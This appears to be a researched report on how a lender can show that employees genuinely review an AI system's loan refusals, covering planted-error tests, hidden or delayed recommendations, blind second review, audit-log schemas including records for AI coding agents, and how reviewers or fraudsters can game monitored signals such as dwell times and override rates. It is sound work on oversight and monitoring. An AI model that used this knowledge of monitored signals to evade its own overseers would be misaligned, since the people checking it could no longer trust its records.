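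Asking reviewers how sure they are cannot replace testing them with planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who checked an AI agent's work were often highly confident after missing a hidden defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for such checks. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

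The lender can't infer its own reviewers' miss rate from any of these studies. Their results vary widely, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks. Putting test cases in the lender's ordinary queue avoids much of that problem.

### Hiding the recommendation

The lender can measure how much the system influences the employee's decisions by hiding the system's recommendation in a random share of cases. The system still computes and stores each recommendation, so the lender can later compare these cases with similar ones where the employee saw the recommendation.

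Suppose the system recommends refusing 400 loan applicants. The employee sees the recommendation for 300 of them and refuses 297 (99%). The software hides it for the other 100, and she refuses 70. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 38. On average, seeing the recommendation led her to refuse about 29 more of every 100 such applications.

This comes closer than an agreement rate to the CJEU's question in OQ's case of whether the score played a determining role. It doesn't show whether the employee reads files when she can see the recommendation, because hiding it may force her to read. Strong influence also doesn't prove that she decides badly, since the system may have been right about all 29. The lender has to find out which recommendations were correct and measure the effect separately for the correct and incorrect ones.

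*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separated results for 122 difficult questions by whether the AI had answered correctly, and it had answered 76 of them wrongly. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy well above the no-AI baseline where the AI was right, but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. One group received no recommendations. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times, and their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

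One group decided alone. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice.

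The professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. An auditor who saw only the 55% agreement rate, without comparing these groups, might conclude that the AI hardly mattered.

In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. This is relevant to claim 5 because such a reviewer might recognise an unfair refusal and still let it stand. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

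Other workplaces may get very different results. In research covered by TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, people followed biased advice far more often. The lender should also repeat the measurement, because a tool's influence can change over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

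The lender can delay the recommendation, rather than hide it completely, until the employee has recorded her own view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this method with medical experts, who estimated whether a tissue measurement was above or below 25% before they saw the AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, but an ordinary log would have recorded all 67 as agreement.

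### Blind second review

The blind recheck that estimates how often the system is wrong can also test the employee's review. A second officer who can see "refuse, confirmed by employee 118" may simply agree. The AI Act's requirement that two people separately verify a biometric match seems to guard against the same problem.

The sample must include cases where the employee accepted the recommendation, because a lender that rechecks only overrides will never find the wrong refusals she accepted.

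Unlike the other two tests, blind review can start after a complaint. The lender could put loan 502 among 20 other files, restore each file to its state on the day of the decision, and give the set to five officers who don't know which one is in dispute. If all five find the repaid debt, the employee who confirmed the refusal either did not examine the file properly or made a mistake her colleagues would not have made. If only one finds it, her failure to find it is weak evidence that she didn't read the file.

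Extra reviewers are less useful when they share a weakness. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's answers usually reduced errors, but not where most individuals missed the target. If each of three officers independently misses 60% of a certain kind of error, a majority vote misses about 65%. Majority agreement with a refusal therefore does not prove the refusal was right, and the lender may need a specialist or outside documents.

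A lender that mainly wants to catch more mistakes may do as well with second reviews as with planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Keeping planted cases out of real decisions

If the test team plants a wrong recommendation in a current application and the reviewer confirms it, the software may refuse a loan to a real person. Using invented applicants or disguised closed files avoids most of this risk. The lender should also use a system that the reviewer does not use to block letters for planted cases, and check the letters sent each day against its list of those cases.

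Loan refusals planted to test reviewers can get into the lender's real data unnoticed. They could distort the override rate, reach a credit agency or become training data for the next scoring model. An auditor should ask how the lender marks and removes them.

Staff may also learn to recognise the tests, as some airport screeners do. Disguised real files are harder to spot than invented ones. Some planted cases should have correct recommendations, so that an employee who recognises a test still doesn't know the answer. The lender can compare dwell times on planted and real cases. If an employee spends three minutes on planted cases and 20 seconds on similar real ones, she has probably worked out which cases are tests, and her score is weak evidence of how she does her ordinary work.

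### Rare errors

People miss rare errors more often than common ones. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which participants checked whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed a quarter of the mismatches when 50% of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of the mismatches when only 10% were. Trained professionals show the same effect.

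A training session in which every second recommendation is wrong will therefore tend to overstate how well reviewers catch errors in a real queue with an error rate of 5%. The physician trials, with errors in three of six cases, may understate the problem for the same reason. The lender can address this by planting errors rarely, within ordinary work, though it will take months to collect enough of them.

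The order of cases also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that two planted errors in a row would measure brief alertness. Telling the employee immediately that she caught a planted error could have a similar effect on the next case.

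Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may increase the vigilance the test is meant to measure. The extra vigilance is useful while the programme runs, but the lender should not assume that reviewers who scored well will still do so a year after it stops.

### Whether a passed test covers loan 502

A good score is evidence about the employee's habits, since it shows what she could do, and mostly did, during the test period. If she had been reading a random half of her files, her chance of catching all 20 planted errors would have been less than one in a million. If she had been reading nine in ten, it would have been about 12%, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that she skipped the file for loan 502.

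The test is more informative about loan 502 if the reviewer received planted cases on the same day. Suppose she confirmed the refusal of that loan at 09:02. If she caught planted errors at 08:50 and 09:15, she was probably reading files that morning. If she confirmed both wrong decisions within seconds of opening the files, the lender would struggle to persuade a court that she had examined the file for loan 502.

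## Designing a record that can show review

A lender specifying new loan software can decide what it will be able to prove in three years about a refusal. Most logs are weakest when the reviewer agrees with the system, because agreement, unlike an override, leaves no visible change. The lender therefore needs to design the log for cases where the system recommends a refusal and an employee reads the file and reaches the same view.

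Suppose the employee, user 118, refuses loan 904 in this way at 09:02. A minimal record would have three fields.

| Field | Entry for loan 904 | Claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| User | 118 | Some support for claim 2, that the named person gave the approval |
| Time | 09:02 | None by itself; it dates the approval |
| Action | "Approved" | Claim 1, that the system recorded an approval |

Even "approved" is ambiguous here, since it could mean that she approved the loan or that she approved the refusal.

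### Building the record field by field

A fuller record of the same decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry for loan 904 | Claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | User 118, password and personal security key, 08:30 | Claim 2 |
| Documents opened | Payslips, 08:56; bank statements, pages 1 to 4, 08:57 | Claim 3, that she had the material open |
| Provisional judgment | 09:00, "Refuse. Rent rose to €1,150 in May, so the repayments are unaffordable" | Claim 4, that she examined the case |
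| Recommendation shown | 09:01, "Refuse", scoring model 4.2 | Claim 4, because her judgment came first |
| Screen contents | Saved copy of each screen, hash a81 | Claim 3 |
| Final decision | 09:02, "Refuse", no change | Claim 1 |
| Authority | May grant up to €20,000; managers reversed 1 of her last 22 grants | Claim 5, that her judgment could have changed the outcome |
| Workload | Fourth case since 08:30; no hourly target | Claim 5, and some support for claim 4 |

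The lender needs the screen contents because an employee can only weigh what the software shows her, and the Citigroup trader's pop-up hid most of its warnings. The loan software should therefore save only what was visible in the window and how far she scrolled. It then writes a hash of the saved copy into the approval entry, which would expose a later substitution. The lender also has to keep the copy, since nobody can reconstruct a screen from its hash.

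Two proposed designs for AI agents give a similar field different names. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists the "information presented" to the approver, along with the approver's authority. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that do spatial work, lists the "evidence viewed". Software can log what it presented, but anyone reading the log has to infer whether the approver viewed it. The lender should name its fields after what the software can observe, such as "shown" or "opened". A field called "documents reviewed" would lead a later reader to treat a mouse click as evidence of reading.

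*Traccia* (2026) describes a governance platform that records the approval, the reviewer's identity and any comments, and presents this as putting the human oversight requirement of Article 14 into practice. For loan 904, those fields would support claims 1 and 2. A comment as specific as the one about the rent could also support claim 4, but a comment such as "looks fine" would not.

The lender can also make clear what the employee is approving. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's actions against a signed authorisation. When an action needs a person's approval, the approver would see the action beside the clause that triggered the request. A loan screen could similarly show the lending rule next to the recommendation. Mandato is still under construction, so there are no results on whether approvers read the clause.

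The software should copy the reviewer's authority and workload into the entry at the moment of decision, because staff lists and lending limits change. Janssen considers Article 14 a stronger legal basis for these fields than Article 12, because a log can technically comply with Article 12 without showing that effective oversight was possible. The reviewer's 1 reversal in 22 grants is more useful than the €20,000 limit, because it shows whether her decisions usually stand.

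### Entering a judgment before the recommendation appears

The provisional judgment is the strongest evidence in the fuller record. The software hides the recommendation until the employee has saved a decision and a reason, which it then locks. If she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation, she enters a second reason and the record keeps the first.

She could not have copied a recommendation she had not seen. Her reason also mentions a rent increase that, in this example, appears only in the bank statements, which is evidence that she read them. This is not proof, because a colleague could have told her about the rent.

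The order of the entries also shows when the system influenced her. Suppose she had first entered "grant", then switched to "refuse" a minute after the recommendation appeared. A log of final decisions would record agreement, as it would for loan 904. The fuller record would show the switch, but not whether it was a mistake, since the system may have pointed out something she had missed.

The method only works if the employee can't tell what the system recommended. If her queue contains only applications the system recommended refusing, she knows the recommendation before she opens a file. The lender has to mix in applications the system would grant, and remove the score from the summary page and the file name.

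She could also enter "refuse" every time without reading. If refusal is the right answer for 70% of the queue, she will be right 70% of the time. The lender can detect this by using cases with known answers, or by having a second officer decide a random sample blind.

The *Stuck on Suggestions* experiment gives only indirect evidence on the separate question of whether entering a judgment first makes people examine cases more carefully. Its medical experts gave their own estimate first and still sometimes abandoned a correct answer to match the AI's, so committing to an answer did not always protect them from bad advice. But the experiment compared the same people's answers before and after the advice, so it doesn't show whether they looked at the images more closely than they would have had they seen the advice from the start.

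The lender could test whether the field improves decisions by randomly assigning cases to two versions of the screen, one that shows the recommendation at once and one that asks for a judgment first, and planting the same kinds of error in both. If employees caught 40% of the planted errors on the first screen and 60% on the second, the lender would need just under 100 planted errors per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Until it has such a result, the lender can defend the field as better evidence of what the employee thought, but should be careful about claiming that it improves her decisions.

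### How published schemas record agreement

Several researchers and companies have published schemas that specify which fields a record should contain. Loan 904 is a useful test of these schemas because a schema that records only interventions would omit the employee's work on that loan.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that logs of system events are not enough to meet Article 12 where people and high-risk AI systems work together. Such logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. But the paper argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight rather than from a single output.

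The paper's Minimum Viable Interaction-Trace Logging Schema would record:

- transfers of authority between person and system;
- the system's declared role and its observed role;
- oversight checkpoints;
- repair episodes, in which someone corrects a misunderstanding or an error;
- grounding signals, which are presumably signs that the person and the system understand the case in the same way;
- who owned the final decision.

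The second item could be particularly useful at the lender, whose policy may describe the score as advisory while employees follow it in 99% of cases. A record of the score's stated and actual roles would show the mismatch. An oversight checkpoint could capture the employee's work on loan 904, even though she changed nothing, depending on what the lender had to enter there.

The paper's legal argument goes further than the text of Article 12, which mostly lets the provider choose which events to log. The paper argues more convincingly that these fields are needed to show oversight than that the Article already requires them. It illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot, so it offers no evidence of how the schema would perform in a real office.

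Solozobov (2026) sets out a more detailed design, the Decision Event Schema, in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*. Each decision produces one record, and software can check whether the required fields are there. Ten fields are always required, including the type of logic behind the decision, the output, the time and a yes-or-no field for whether a human override occurred. The reviewer's name is not among the ten, and whether it is required depends on how the lender classifies the decision.

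| How the lender could record loan 904 | Override occurred? | Reviewer's identity and reason |
|---|---|---|
| As the model's decision | No | Not required |
| As a human decision | No | Required |
| As the model's decision, with an override of the type "approval" | Yes | Required, with the system's output, the final output and the time |

All three records seem to pass the schema's checks, even the one that omits the employee. The lender would be tempted to record every click as a "human decision", as with the person-or-algorithm field in the trading rules. If the lender adopts this schema, it should set the classification in advance and require a name and a reason whenever a person has to confirm.

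The required reason can still be "OK". The schema also has no standard field for a judgment made before the output appeared, though its design allows extensions. An optional field records the time between the system's output and the person's override. Solozobov calls this a partial signal, because a very short time may indicate rubber-stamping, and says measuring the quality of oversight remains an open problem. In a later paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), Solozobov concedes that the data in such records cannot by themselves distinguish substantive overrides from ceremonial ones.

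In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a record for software written by AI agents. Both work for JFrog, a software company with a product interest in the subject. When a developer commits a change (saves it to the shared code), the agent's supporting software signs a statement that lists the agent's sessions, the model, the tools, an owner and, optionally, the reviewers. Hashes connect the statement to the session logs and the code.

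The reviewer field is optional in the general format. It is mandatory when a developer works alongside the agent, but the reviewer is then "the same developer" who owns the change. In the worked example, ada@myorg.com is both owner and reviewer. Ada may well have checked the agent's code carefully, but a reader who sees a filled reviewer field could easily assume that a second person had checked it.

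The statement is also weak evidence that Ada reviewed anything. The supporting software signs it, so the field contains the software's report about her rather than her own declaration, which a signature under the FDA's Part 11 would provide. The times run from 08:51, when the first session began, to 09:10, when she committed the code, and no field shows when she did her review or what was on her screen.

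Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not make the claims in a statement true. They describe the components but do not report running them, and the example files do not come from a real deployment.

Their design has two features worth copying. It keeps the logs and the signing key where the agent cannot reach them, and the lender could likewise store its records outside the loan team's control. It also allows a gate, which blocks a change if its record fails a rule. A rule that only requires the reviewer field to be filled would let Ada's change through, but a company could instead require the reviewer and the owner to be different people.

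### Time, storage and the monitoring of staff

Recording a decision takes much less time than reviewing it. If reading a typical file takes 150 seconds and recording a provisional judgment takes another 30, an employee can handle 160 cases in eight hours. A lender that now has one employee confirming 480 refusals a day would need three. Five-sixths of their time would go on reading files, which the lender was already supposed to be paying staff to do.

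Storage is cheap at this scale. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for the shortest version of his record and 5 to 20 kilobytes for the fullest, though he has not measured either in a working system. At 480 cases a day for 250 days, the fullest version would need at most 2.4 gigabytes a year. Saving five one-megabyte screen copies per case would add 600 gigabytes a year. His warning that full records are infeasible above about 100,000 decisions a second applies to automated systems, not to offices where people read files.

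The lender could keep full records for only some cases. The Decision Event Schema marks each record as full, sampled or lightweight, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from a missing one. But if a refused applicant's case fell outside the sample, only the short record would exist. Refusals are the decisions most likely to lead to complaints, so the lender should probably keep a full record of every refusal and use short records only for loans it grants.

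Monitoring staff is harder to justify. The fuller record shows which pages an employee opened, how long she took, and how often she changed her mind. This is her personal data, so the GDPR requires the lender to have a legal basis and a specified purpose for collecting it, tell her about it, collect no more than necessary, and delete it once the lender no longer needs it. A record of which documents she opened seems proportionate to the purpose of showing review, but continuous video of her face would be much harder to defend.

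Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states and collective agreements add more specific rules for employees' data. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives a works council, the elected body that represents employees, a say in the introduction of technical devices designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. A lender with a German works council should expect to negotiate the record's fields before switching them on.

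The lender should also be careful about using the records to evaluate its reviewers. The AI Act lists AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance among its high-risk uses, so scoring reviewers with one could give the lender a second set of logging and oversight duties. Automatically dismissing a reviewer because of her dwell times could also be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

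Privacy concerns can also affect what companies design their logs to record. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system tracked use by customer organisation rather than by individual overseer. Tracking individuals would have required changes to the company's log-in and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

Pseudonyms can partly protect reviewers' privacy. The loan record can identify the reviewer as "user 118" while the personnel department keeps the list matching numbers to names and releases it only for a complaint or an audit. The lender can also delete page-by-page timings sooner than the decision and its reason, though it would then have less evidence if the applicant sued in the third year.

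Applicants need protection too, because a saved screen may show their bank statements. Solozobov recommends storing hashes of personal data instead of the data itself. But if the lender later erases the originals, an auditor can only use a hash to check whether a bank statement matches the erased one, and cannot see what the employee saw. Where an auditor will need to read the contents, he suggests keeping encrypted copies and holding the keys separately.

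### When a field becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Review records are especially vulnerable to this because the reviewer produces the data that her manager uses to judge her.

Suppose the lender worries about two-second confirmations and orders staff to keep every file open for at least 150 seconds. An employee who used to click through now opens the file, answers her email and confirms at 152 seconds. If the lender still expects 480 cases a day, opening them one at a time would take at least 20 hours, so she opens several at once. A short dwell time used to be a useful warning sign, but now the log shows a cluster of cases just over the limit, and the auditor can no longer tell from the times who was reading.

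Other fields can fail in similar ways. If the lender requires staff to open every document, they can click through seven in four seconds. If it expects them to override 5% of recommendations, they can choose the cases least likely to cause trouble. If they must give a reason for each decision, they may be tempted to paste one in.

If an employee must explain her provisional judgment only when it differs from the software's recommendation, she can save time by entering whatever she expects the software to recommend. The lender should therefore ask for a reason in every case, before the recommendation appears, so that agreeing is no quicker than disagreeing.

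A field is harder to game in this way when faking it takes about as much work as the review. An employee would normally have to find the rent in the bank statements to write "Rent rose to €1,150 in May". A colleague can check that reason against the file, but not what she was doing during 150 seconds. AI tools weaken this protection because an employee could give the file to a chatbot and paste in the specific, accurate reason it returns. The lender would have to restrict such tools at the loan desk or ask employees about a few of their reasons afterwards.

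Data that the employee does not produce are even more reliable. The queue software records her workload, and the results of known-answer cases depend on whether she found the error. Her manager can still manipulate both, for example by lightening the queue in the week of an audit, so someone outside the loan department should choose the test cases and the dates.

Solozobov accepts that his own schema would drift towards "compliance ritual", as other documentation does, and that organisations must keep checking for it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* adds that a fraudster who understands the monitored signals can keep override rates and other statistics looking normal while fraud increases. Reviewers under pressure could also keep their statistics looking normal, and with less skill, since they only need to know which numbers their manager checks.

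Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to confirm an AI agent's actions and how often they abandon the request, to find out whether they bypass the oversight screen. A lender could similarly use its timing data to find badly designed screens and overloaded shifts, as long as it kept the times out of staff appraisals.
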